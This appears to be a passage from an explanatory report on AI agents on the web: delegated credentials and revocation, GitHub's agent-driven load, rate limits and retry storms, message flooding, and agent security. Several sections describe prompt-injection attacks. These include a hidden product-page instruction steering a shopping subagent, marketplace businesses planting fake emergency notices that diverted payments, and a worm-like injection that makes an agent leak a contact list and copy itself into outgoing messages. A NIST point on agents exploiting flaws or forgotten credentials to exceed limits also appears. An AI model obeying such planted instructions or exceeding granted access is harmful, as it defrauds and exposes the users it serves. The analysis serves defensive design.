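An agent can instead use verifiable credentials, which are signed statements it presents directly to a service without involving a central provider each time. The holder can reveal only the parts a service needs. South and colleagues consider this approach better for privacy, but note that OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for renewing and revoking permissions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes KYA-OS, a framework of this kind that the identity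 company Vouched donated to the foundation in March 2026. It has three conformance levels, and revocation support begins only at the second, so a merchant whose partner adopts KYA-OS should ask which level the partner has reached.

### A chain of permissions

Suppose Ruth needs a suitcase and some clothes for a trip to Lisbon. At 2 p.m. on Monday, she allows her agent to spend up to $500 at five named shops over the next week. The agent creates a subagent to buy the suitcase and allows it to spend up to $100 at one shop within the next hour.

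| | Ruth to agent | Agent to subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $500 | $100 |
| Shops | Five named shops | bags.example |
| Goods | Luggage and clothing | Luggage |
| Expires | Next Monday, 2 p.m. | Today, 3 p.m. |
| May delegate further | Yes | No |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, requires each step to narrow what it passes on, so that nobody can delegate more than they hold. It also requires the receiving service to check the whole chain. If the subagent finds a suitcase for $84 and orders it at 2:20, the shop's software can check that:

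1. Ruth signed the first credential, and it names the agent's public key.
2. The agent signed the second credential with the matching private key, and it names the subagent's public key.
3. The subagent signed the order with its own private key, so the caller isn't a thief with a copy of the credentials.
4. Every limit in the second credential falls within the first. Here, $100 is less than $500, bags.example is one of the five shops, and 3 p.m. today comes before next Monday.
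5. The order is for luggage, costs no more than $100 and arrived before 3 p.m.
6. Neither Ruth nor the agent has revoked a credential in the chain.

If the agent had given the subagent $600, the fourth check would fail even though the agent's signature was genuine. A faulty or misled agent therefore can't create authority that Ruth never gave it.

These checks do not keep Ruth's agent within her $500 budget, though. The agent could create six subagents and give each of them $100. Every credential would be valid, since $100 is less than $500, but together the subagents could spend $600. Each shop sees only the chains presented to it, so it cannot add up what the subagents spend elsewhere. A subagent can even overspend at a single shop if it places two $60 orders and the software compares each with the $100 limit without adding them up. A shop can keep a running total for one credential, but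 only someone who sees every purchase, such as a payment provider, can keep a running total for the whole budget.

Another difficulty is that when a chain crosses between organisations, two companies may describe the same permission in different terms. South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and passes on the user's limits in plain English. Bob replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in the 2025 transactions. The user or Alice approves it, and Bob later provides a record of what it accessed. The user can then see how Bob interpreted the limits, but still depends on the company that runs Bob to enforce them.

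### Why revocation lags

At 2:10 Ruth changes her mind and revokes the agent's credential. She may not know that the subagent exists, and she shouldn't need to. The subagent's authority depends on the agent's, so a shop that checks both credentials at 2:20 will reject the order. If the agent had created fifty subagents, Ruth's one revocation would end the authority of all fifty. A shop that checks only the subagent's credential would miss Ruth's revocation, because the agent has not revoked the subagent's credential.

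Many services prefer to check credentials offline. Their software saves the public keys it needs and then verifies signatures and expiry times by itself. This is fast, works when the provider is down, and doesn't tell the provider where Ruth shops. But the credential that Ruth signed at 2:00 looks exactly the same at 2:20, whatever she did at 2:10. How long the subagent can go on buying depends on how the shop checks:

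| How the shop checks | When the subagent loses access |
|---|---|
| Asks the provider about both credentials at every order | 2:10 |
| Downloads a list of revoked credentials every quarter of an hour | 2:15 |
| Checks only signatures and expiry times | 3:00 |

In the last case, the agent itself could keep buying for almost a week, because its own credential expires the following Monday.

Providers can shorten the delay by issuing credentials that last only a few minutes and refusing to renew them once the user revokes permission. If they lasted five minutes, Ruth's revocation would take effect everywhere within five minutes. But the agent would have to renew its credential 2,016 times to work for the whole week, and a failure at the provider would soon stop it.

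South and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. An agent could spare its user repeated logins by presenting a delegation token directly to each service, but the service would have weaker evidence that the token is still current. Involving the provider every time gives the service stronger evidence but also lets the provider record everywhere the agent goes. A user who wants to be able to stop an agent instantly may therefore have to give up some privacy.

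Revocation also can't undo what an agent has already done. Commenting on NIST's August post, someone from the identity company Atsign argued that revocation has to reach data a service has already delivered, and said Atsign's product does this. That may be possible for copies in systems the company controls. But if the agent has sent Ruth's passport number to a stranger, revoking its credential won't get the number back.

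### What NIST and the IETF are working on

Booth and colleagues' February concept paper on agents inside companies is mostly a list of questions. They ask whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task, and how to give it the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. An agent might also combine several sources of data into an answer more sensitive than any of them, so they ask how to decide whether an employee may see that answer. They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof, how to link each action to a human's authorization, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

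The paper proposes to build on existing standards. Besides OAuth and OpenID Connect, the candidates include:

- Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data, which relies on OAuth for permissions.
- SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.
- SCIM, which could create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems.
- Next Generation Access Control, which can change an agent's permissions in response to events.

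Booth and colleagues suggest trying these on agents that help with office work, analyse security data, or write and deploy software. They plan to publish a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

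In its August blog post, which drew on the responses, NIST argues that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Companies can already do much of this with OAuth and SPIFFE. Consumer services have a harder task because they don't control their customers' agents. The FIDO standards body is exploring authenticators for agents that would be tied to their users' identities, but NIST says the work is at an early stage and warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. On 27 October, NIST published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which it had announced in August as an account of the identity and authorization principles that a durable design for agents needs.

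Subagents came up at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in a joint session of the OAuth group and a group on workload identity. A workload is a running program, and a subagent can be one. Its workload identity shows a service which program is calling, while an OAuth token shows what the caller may do. A shop dealing with Ruth's subagent might want both. Flanagan, who attended, considers it an open question what a service needs to know about a subagent. NIST also points to a proposed specification called Transaction Tokens, which aims to carry permissions along a chain of programs and narrow them along the way.

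Another session at the meeting, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, covered how to trace agents' actions and the authority behind them. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which IETF participants use to explore a topic that does not yet have a working group. Flanagan expects that deciding what information to pass along will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to carry it.

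In the suitcase order, for example, a shop that sees the whole chain learns that the subagent may pay up to $100 for an $84 suitcase and that Ruth has set aside $500. If the shop can set a different price for each visitor, it has a reason to charge $99. The agent could hide the $500 limit by using a verifiable credential that reveals only some of its contents, but then the shop couldn't directly check that the subagent's $100 is within that limit. It would need a provider to confirm this, or a more elaborate cryptographic proof.

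### Valid credentials and unwanted actions

The shop's checks establish that Ruth gave the agent certain powers and that the order falls within them, but not that she would want the order. Suppose a seller hides an instruction on a product page for AI assistants to choose its $98 suitcase over a better one at $84. If the subagent obeys, the order passes all six checks. The seller hasn't stolen a key or forged a signature, and the shop's records show a properly authorized purchase.

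The credential still limits Ruth's loss to $100, whereas a password would have exposed her whole account. South and colleagues recommend strict resource limits for this reason, because ordinary software can enforce them even after an attacker has tricked the model. But the cap applies to each subagent separately. If 10,000 of them read the page and one in 200 obeys, the seller gets 50 extra orders worth $4,900, and no buyer loses enough to attract much attention.

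NIST warns that agents may also get around their limits. An agent with a broad goal can try many ways to reach it, and may exploit a security flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The shop would then check a different credential from the one Ruth issued, or none at all.

Narrower permissions reduce these risks, but they also make the agent less useful. If Ruth authorized only one particular suitcase at one price, a hidden instruction could do little harm, but she would have to choose the suitcase herself. Some of what she wants, such as a room that is "quiet and central", also can't be expressed as a list of resources and amounts.

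A delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal. South and colleagues suggest that a service could use this summary to direct the agent to the right pages. It might also help to catch misuse. If Ruth signs "a light cabin suitcase for four days" before the agent starts browsing, no web page can change those words. A person or another language model still has to judge whether the $98 suitcase fits that description, and if a model does this, the seller can try to mislead it too.

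Booth and colleagues propose recording where an agent's instructions and data came from, and using that record to decide which actions to allow. A company could then require approval for any payment influenced by outside text. This should work better for an office agent that mostly reads internal files than for Ruth's shopping agent, because nearly everything hers reads comes from strangers.

The most direct check is to show Ruth the order before the agent places it. The summary she sees should come from the shop's own record, since an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction may also describe the purchase misleadingly. Even an accurate summary won't include the $84 suitcase that the agent passed over. To avoid consent fatigue, South and colleagues would leave routine actions to fixed rules and ask the user only about rare or sensitive ones. NIST mentions another approach that AI companies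 are developing, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole job at the start. This would interrupt Ruth less often, but she would be approving the plan before the agent had read any pages that might mislead it.

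## How much load do agents create, and can rate limits hold it?

A travel site that lets Ruth's agent search it also needs enough computing power to respond. Shopping agents are still too rare to strain many sites. Coding agents are much more common, and GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is redesigning its systems largely because of them.

Programmers on GitHub save each set of changes as a commit and upload commits in batches called pushes. Someone who wants their changes added to a project opens a pull request, which other people can review and merge. Agents can do all of this too, at any hour and many at a time.

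### GitHub's growth in 2026

In April, Willison (2026) quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), monthly commits then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August.

The doubling is better evidence than the jump from 2025 because the April and August figures come from the same post. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), a news report on GitHub's annual statistics, gives 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier. That implies up to 1.5 billion commits in September 2025 alone, more than Daigle's total for the whole year. GitHub's staff have probably counted commits in different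 ways, so the fourteenfold rise may partly reflect a change of method.

Agents started 17% of GitHub pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, EconoTimes reports. They started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that total pull requests rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that agents account for somewhat more than half of the increase. Pull requests that GitHub did not attribute to agents also grew, perhaps because people were working faster with AI help or because GitHub failed to recognise some agents.

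Agents are less prominent in widely used public code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories (project folders) of critical open-source software. The share of pull requests in them with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. This count misses agents whose users don't credit them.

### Growth and faults in the outages

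GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided to design for 30 times its scale at that time. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) attributes this mainly to a sharp rise in agent-based development since late December. A single pull request can involve file storage, search, notifications, permissions and several databases, so more pull requests increase the load on all of them.

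The outages themselves had more mixed causes. *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues* describes several problems that combined on Monday 9 February. Two days earlier, GitHub's engineers had made the system refresh its stored copies of users' settings every 2 hours instead of every 12, so that customers would see a new AI model quickly. Two popular apps had also released updates that accidentally made more than ten times as many read requests. On Monday, many people installed the updates as weekday traffic peaked, GitHub released another model, and the database that handles logins could not keep up. In its February availability report, GitHub (2026) put the disruption at about 2 hours 43 minutes and attributed it to the change in the refresh setting.

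Growth was a more direct cause of the outage on 17 August, which lasted nearly eight hours. Traffic to one data centre reached a new peak, and a helper program that managed a service's network connections hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The overload spread to the machines that distribute traffic and then to the login checks that many other services needed. GitHub called this a capacity failure and denied that a code or configuration change had caused it. But *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an incident write-up in which GitHub blamed a "misconfigured policy" for the failure to add capacity. The policy tracked the load on the main service but not on the helper. Both accounts can be true if the mistake was there before traffic grew enough to expose it.

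GitHub (2026) attributed two of the five incidents in its August availability report to failures at outside suppliers. The other three, including the one on 17 August, happened when systems near their limits received a burst of traffic or lost some machines during a routine update. Some surges may be unrelated to coding agents. GitHub suspected that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, overloaded its search system on 27 April.

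Agents therefore account for much of GitHub's growth, but they are less to blame for any particular outage. In its accounts of the 9 February and 17 August outages, GitHub doesn't attribute the extra traffic to agents. GitHub also sells coding agents, so it has some interest in blaming its problems on booming demand. Even so, faster growth leaves engineers less time to find a bad setting before it causes an outage.

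### How long thirtyfold capacity would last

If load doubles every four months, it reaches 30 times its starting level in about 20 months (4 × log₂ 30). Counting from February 2026, GitHub would use up the planned capacity around October 2027. The original tenfold plan would have lasted about 13 months.

This calculation assumes that load grows in step with commits and that the pace continues. Other measures give more time:

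| Measure | Growth | Time to grow thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, April to August 2026 | Doubled in 4 months | 20 months |
| Commits, September 2025 to September 2026 | About fivefold in 12 months | 25 months |
| Merged pull requests, April to August 2026 | From about 90 to 130 million a month | 37 months |

GitHub's main response has been to add capacity. Hüber reports in *GitHub*, a German news article, that the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in 2026. It also plans to separate computing from storage, which it expects to raise total throughput by up to 35 times. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents a design meant to let thousands of agents push to a single repository at once. The owner of a small travel site usually can't respond this way because they don't have Microsoft's resources.

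### Agents and crawlers on the wider web

On ordinary websites, most automated traffic still comes from older kinds of bot. Packer's November count put agents at 0.2% of all visitors, or about 1 in 300 when ordinary bots were excluded. Ordinary bots therefore made up roughly 40% of visitors, about 200 times the agents' share. The count doesn't show how many of them were training crawlers, which collect pages for building AI models.

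Sites need to treat agents differently from crawlers that collect training data. A site's owner can make a crawler wait until 4 a.m. without inconveniencing customers, but a customer whose agent is booking a flight may lose the fare if the agent has to wait that long. Crawler traffic also depends mainly on how many companies are collecting data and how often they return, while agent traffic grows with the number of users and the pages each task requires.

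Sometimes a site's staff can't tell who is behind a surge. A GitHub incident notice from 9 November is titled *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026). Those users could have been people, crawlers, agents or an attacker's machines.

### How a token bucket limits requests

One standard way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. The site keeps a count of tokens for each caller, which rises by *r* a minute up to a maximum of *b*. Each request uses one token. When a caller has no tokens left, the site refuses or delays further requests. The site therefore serves at most *b + rt* requests from each caller in *t* minutes.

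Suppose a travel site sets *b* at 20 and *r* at 10. A person who makes twenty searches won't notice the limit. Ruth's agent needs 420 searches across five sites, or 84 on each. It can make 20 immediately and the other 64 as tokens arrive, so it finishes in a little over six minutes. In an hour, one caller can make at most 20 + (10 × 60) = 620 searches.

A limit on each caller protects the site from one heavy user but not from many callers at once. If ten thousand travellers' agents each make 84 searches in the same hour, the site gets 840,000 searches without any agent exceeding its limit. A cap on the whole server avoids that problem but slows everyone who uses it. GitHub (2021) described removing such a cap, which was meant to stop one customer from crowding out the others but had slowed pushes on each file server for years.

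### The cost of another identity

A caller with *n* identities gets *n* buckets, and so up to *n(b + rt)* requests. Using many identities to get around the rate limit is a Sybil attack. Suppose a scraper, someone who copies a site's data in bulk, wants a million fares within an hour. If each account allows 620 searches in that time, the scraper needs 1,613 accounts. If the site's owner tightens the limit tenfold, to a bucket of 2 tokens and a refill of 1 a minute, the scraper needs 16,130 accounts.

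The table shows what those accounts would cost at three illustrative prices.

| Price of one identity | Limit of 620 searches an hour | Limit of 62 searches an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $16 | $161 |
| $5 | $8,065 | $80,650 |
| $50 | $80,650 | $806,500 |

How well a rate limit works depends on how much it costs to get another identity. When accounts cost a cent each, even the tighter limit barely inconveniences the scraper, while Ruth's agent now needs 82 minutes on each site. Raising the price of an identity to $5 makes the scraper's bill 500 times larger without slowing her agent at all.

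That cost depends on what the site counts as an identity. A new email account may be almost free, and a web domain costs a few dollars. Verified legal identities are much harder to get in large numbers, but requiring one burdens people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

How long each account lasts also matters. The table is based on a scraper that uses each account for one hour. If nobody blocks the accounts for 30 days, the same 1,613 accounts can make almost 700 million searches. At $5 an account, each search costs about a thousandth of a cent, so finding and blocking bad accounts quickly can matter as much as the limit itself.

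### How retries multiply traffic

Software often retries a failed request, which works well for a brief fault but can make an overload much worse. Suppose Ruth's agent sends a search to a travel site's gateway, the gateway passes it to a fare service, and the fare service queries a database. The agent, the gateway and the fare service each make up to four attempts before giving up.

If the database is failing, the fare service queries it four times for every request from the gateway. The gateway makes four such requests for every one from the agent, and the agent also tries four times. One search becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries, just when the database is least able to handle them. Engineers call this a retry storm. If a main agent also restarts the subagent after each failure, for up to four attempts in all, the total could reach 256.

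GitHub had a milder version of this problem on 17 August. Delayed replies triggered a hidden bug in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, which then sent many extra requests. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, according to the write-up that Hochstein quotes. GitHub's engineers couldn't quickly fix the software on users' computers, so they blocked the requests on GitHub's side and gradually let them back in.

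The usual remedy is for software to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that thousands of callers don't all retry at once. Engineers can also set a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of ordinary requests. With a budget of 10% at each of the three layers, traffic to the database can rise by only a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33) instead of 64-fold. After the August outages, GitHub began applying retry limits and budgets between its own services. These measures have little effect on users beyond showing them errors sooner, but a site's owner can't make an outside operator adopt them, so the site still has to be able to refuse excess requests without using much computing power.

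### Limits per principal and queues

A site could give each principal one bucket, shared by all of that person's agents and subagents. Ruth would then gain nothing by starting fifty instances. The site would need her operator to attach a stable code for her account, such as Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, to each request. A dishonest operator could invent users, so the site would also need a limit on the operator as a whole. New operators would probably start with a low limit, which would burden small, honest companies. Ruth could still get a second bucket by signing up with another operator, unless the two operators shared an identifier for her, which would also make her easier to track.

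Queues share capacity by making callers wait. A simple queue serves requests in the order they arrive, so a person who sends one search just after an agent sends 84 waits for all 84. A fair queue takes one request from each principal in turn. The person then waits for only one of the agent's searches, and the agent bears most of the delay. But fair queues have the same weakness as rate limits, because a scraper with 1,613 accounts gets 1,613 turns.

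Queues can absorb a short burst but not a lasting excess. If a site can answer 100 requests a second and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a second. After ten minutes it holds 30,000 requests, and a new one waits five minutes. Some people will have given up by the time their requests reach the front. GitHub had a related problem during an outage on 6 August, when its machines picked up jobs that were no longer valid and got stuck retrying them, which delayed valid jobs.

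When a queue becomes too long, the site has to drop some requests. In June, GitHub (2026) was using 5% of live traffic to test a system that discards low-priority queries when a database is under stress. In August, GitHub's overload protection for code storage handled 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delay by 78%. On 26 August, however, engineers had to limit incoming work to another database by hand, and they initially set the limit slightly too high. Dropping requests places the burden on the users whose requests the site's operators rank lowest. If the operators rank all agents lowest, that includes agents working for people with disabilities who find the ordinary site hard to use.

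### Charging for requests

A price per request removes the advantage of having many identities. At a tenth of a cent per search, Ruth pays 42 cents for all 420 searches, and the scraper pays $1,000 for a million, whether it uses one account or 1,613. A free allowance restores some of that advantage. If every account gets 100 free searches, the scraper can open 10,000 accounts at a cent each and pay $100 instead of $1,000.

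GitHub has moved towards charging by use for Copilot. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese analysis of GitHub's troubles, reports that a few heavy users were consuming hundreds of dollars' worth of computing on subscriptions costing a few dollars a month. GitHub first capped how much customers could use per session and per week. From 1 June it charged them for the amount of text the models processed, in credits worth one cent each. This charge discourages waste by Copilot users but does not apply to every push to GitHub.

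Charging for requests burdens people with little money and those who make many low-value requests, such as researchers comparing fares. A rich company can pay and take most of the capacity. Sites also need a way to collect charges as small as a tenth of a cent, because an ordinary card payment costs more than that to process.

Proof of work requires callers to do a computation instead of paying money. The site sends a random puzzle, and the caller has to find a number that, combined with the puzzle and hashed, gives a code starting with a set number of zeros. The only practical method is trial and error, but the site can check an answer with one calculation. If the code has to start with 20 binary zeros, the caller needs about a million attempts on average.

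If a laptop can make a million attempts a second, the puzzle adds about one second to each search, or seven minutes over Ruth's 420 searches. The scraper needs about 290 hours of processor time for a million searches, which costs less than $6 at two cents an hour. Making the puzzle 128 times harder raises the bill to about $750, but a phone ten times slower than the laptop would then need more than 20 minutes for a single search. Proof of work therefore burdens people with old devices most. For an operator that already pays to run a large language model at every step, the easier puzzle would add very little to the bill.

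### Agent channels

All these remedies limit access to pages built for people. The agent channels that Chan and colleagues propose would instead keep agent traffic to an existing service separate from other traffic.

A travel site might offer a channel for agents at agents.travel.example. Agents would sign their requests, and the site would reply with plain data instead of web pages. The channel could have its own servers, rate limits and queue, and use no more than a fifth of the site's total capacity. If agents overloaded it, people could still book through the ordinary site. Staff could close the channel in an emergency.

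The channel can reduce the load as well as contain it. Ruth's agent makes 84 searches on each site because the search page accepts only one airport and one departure date at a time. A channel could let it ask for the cheapest four-day trip in March from any of three airports. The agent would need five requests, one per site, instead of 420. Each would take more work to answer than an ordinary search, but the site could avoid running the same checks and building a page 84 times.

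Operators would have good reason to use such a channel if it were faster and more reliable than clicking through pages. They would have less reason if it left out discounts, showed higher prices or had very low limits, and their agents could then go back to the ordinary site and pass as people. Site owners have a reason not to offer the channel, because a person browsing sees advertisements and offers of extra legroom that an agent would skip. They would also have to pay to build and maintain it, which is harder for a small guesthouse than for a large booking company.

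Giving agents a separate web address does not isolate them if they still share a database or login system with ordinary users. On 17 August, a problem in GitHub's shared login path affected many services. A travel site that used the same login system for agents and its ordinary pages could fail in the same way. GitHub is now separating its critical systems and removing dependencies between them, which takes far more work than adding a web address.

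A site's owner also can't reliably force agents into the channel. An agent driving an ordinary browser can look like a person, and a screen reader, a price tracker or a company's testing software may look like an agent. Sometimes a person and an agent take turns in the same browser window. Suppose a site has a million visitors, of whom 0.2% are agents, as in Packer's count. A detector that flags 95% of agents and 1% of everyone else would flag 1,900 agents and 9,980 other visitors. If the owner sent every flagged visitor to the agent channel, about 84% of them would be there by mistake.

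A safer approach is to let agents identify themselves and to limit resource-intensive actions for everyone on the ordinary site. The travel site could allow 30 searches an hour on the ordinary site and 620 through the channel for identified agents. Most people would never reach the lower limit, and an operator that wanted more searches would have a reason to sign its requests. An operator could still avoid the channel by creating many accounts, so the site would also have to make new accounts harder to create or block abusive ones quickly.

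## What happens when agents flood people and other agents with messages?

Agents have made messages very easy to send, but each one still takes up the time of whoever has to read it. The owner of a travel site can meet extra demand by adding servers, while a guesthouse owner who gets 200 enquiries has only limited time to read them.

### When sending pays

Sending a message pays when the chance of a response (*p*) times the value of a response (*V*) exceeds the cost of sending (*c*):

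*p × V > c*

If a response is worth $20 to the sender and each message costs a tenth of a cent to write and send, the sender breaks even at one response per 20,000 messages. If the recipient's mail service charges the sender one cent per message, the cost rises to 1.1 cents and the sender needs one response per 1,800 messages or so to break even.

The formula leaves out the time readers lose. If 20,000 people each spend ten seconds on a message before deleting it, together they lose about 56 hours so that the sender can earn $20. Most people could recognise older bulk mail at a glance, which kept this loss down. If an agent tailors each message so well that the reader needs two minutes to judge it, the same mailing wastes 667 hours.

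Honest senders cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers each have one vacancy. If everyone applies for ten jobs, the average employer receives 100 applications. If everyone has an agent apply for all 100, each employer receives 1,000, and there are still only 100 jobs. An applicant who went back to sending ten would fall behind the others. A public office with a legal duty to answer every complaint is worse off than the employers, who can stop reading once they have found enough good applicants.

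### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 its small team offered rewards for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The scheme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explains why he and his colleagues closed it on 31 January. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads it. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% did. The maintainers therefore had to read more than twenty reports to find one vulnerability, where they had once read fewer than seven. Many of the bad reports were "AI slop", text that someone had generated with AI and not checked.

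Ending the rewards was an attempt to lower the value of a response. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted junk reports, but it can't have been the only cause because, according to HackerOne's figures, reports to similar projects that also paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports had then risen to about double the 2025 rate. But almost none were junk any more, and 15–16% described a real vulnerability. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Better AI models probably explain the improvement more than curl's decision does, because it appeared in so many projects at about the same time.

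Accurate reports proved harder to handle. Someone has to confirm each real flaw, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. On 14 May, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compares to two months' worth two years earlier. Later that month, in *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described working through reports almost all day and worrying about his colleagues' health.

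Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that only one person tried to get around the closure by email and that no emergency arose. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. But a pause mostly postpones reports, and Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

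By November the problem was completely different from a year before. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes what happened after curl joined a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code for flaws. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. A perfect filter for false reports would have removed only those four. The other 41 identified real problems, though mostly ones no user had ever run into.

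Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years reported such flaws. The policy gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are not severe. He expects the flood to last at least several more months.

### Papers on arXiv

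arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteers check submissions before they appear. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

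arXiv tightened its rules in stages. In 2025, 404 Media reported that its computer science section would restrict review articles and opinion pieces, which are especially easy to produce with AI. From 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose only slightly, from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month is too short to tell whether the author cap halted the growth or had almost no effect.

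The cap may have only a modest effect. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns. It would also do little even if nobody evaded it, since 21,000 researchers could each submit two papers a month and send arXiv 42,000 papers without breaking the rule.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteers have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half a researcher's monthly allowance. But if arXiv posted everything, readers would have to check the papers themselves, and many would repeat the same work.

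### Agents that read offers from other agents

Agents don't get tired, so people could have their agents read the messages for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents choose among messages from other agents. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers and service agents sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

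A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searched for restaurants, asked some of them questions, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

*utility = V × F − P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is twice the average price of what the customer wanted. *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. Buying them for $10 at a suitable restaurant scores 12, and buying them for $10 at one without live music scores −10.

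When the researchers gave assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With an ordinary search, longer lists of results led to worse choices. Going from three results to a hundred lowered the customers' total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them but gained nothing by it.

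Every model also strongly preferred the first offer to arrive. Assistants accepted it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. This preference hurts customers when a poor offer arrives first, though not when the offers are equally good. It also gives every business a reason to send an offer instantly to anyone who asks, whether or not the offer suits them.

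Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the assistants through their descriptions. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted prompt injections. One injection imitated an emergency notice that competitors were closed or under FBI investigation. Injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the assistant ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to the emergency notice, and only sometimes.

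Much stronger models are now in use, so these rates may no longer hold. The experiment also didn't include unsolicited messages, because businesses could reply to assistants but could not message them first. A real marketplace could adopt that rule as a defence against flooding. Ruth's agent would then read only answers to its own questions, and a new guesthouse could reach her only through search results.

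### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon listed 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned all the accounts, an average of 88 each. The site had no rate limit on registration, so one person with a short program could have added millions more. It also didn't check that an agent was an AI system, so people could post posing as agents.

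Wiz concluded that the network was largely people running fleets of bots. The figures show that the number of agents was a poor measure of how many people took part, but not who wrote the posts, since an owner's 88 agents might have posted on their own or never posted at all.

The open database also contained the access token for every agent, so an intruder could have posted as any of them. It exposed the agents' private messages too, some of which contained passwords for outside services. After Moltbook's first repairs, anyone could still edit existing posts, which Wiz's researchers proved by replacing one with a harmless test message. Moltbook fixed the last flaw about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

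An attacker could have used the same access to put a prompt injection in a post that thousands of agents were about to read. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly notes that the tokens would have let an attacker plant instructions under another agent's name.

### How a prompt injection can spread

An injection can also pass from one agent to another without a shared forum. Suppose a scammer sends Ruth's agent an enquiry with a hidden instruction:

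1. The instruction tells the agent to send the scammer Ruth's contact list, and to add the same instruction to every message it writes.
2. Ruth's agent obeys. Its next forty messages to guesthouses look normal but carry the hidden text.
3. Some of the guesthouses use agents to answer their mail. A few of those obey too, and their replies to other customers pass the instruction on.

Whether a message spreads widely among agents depends on how many others each affected agent goes on to affect, which epidemiologists call *R*. Here, *R* is the number of agents that receive the message from an affected agent, multiplied by the share that obey it.

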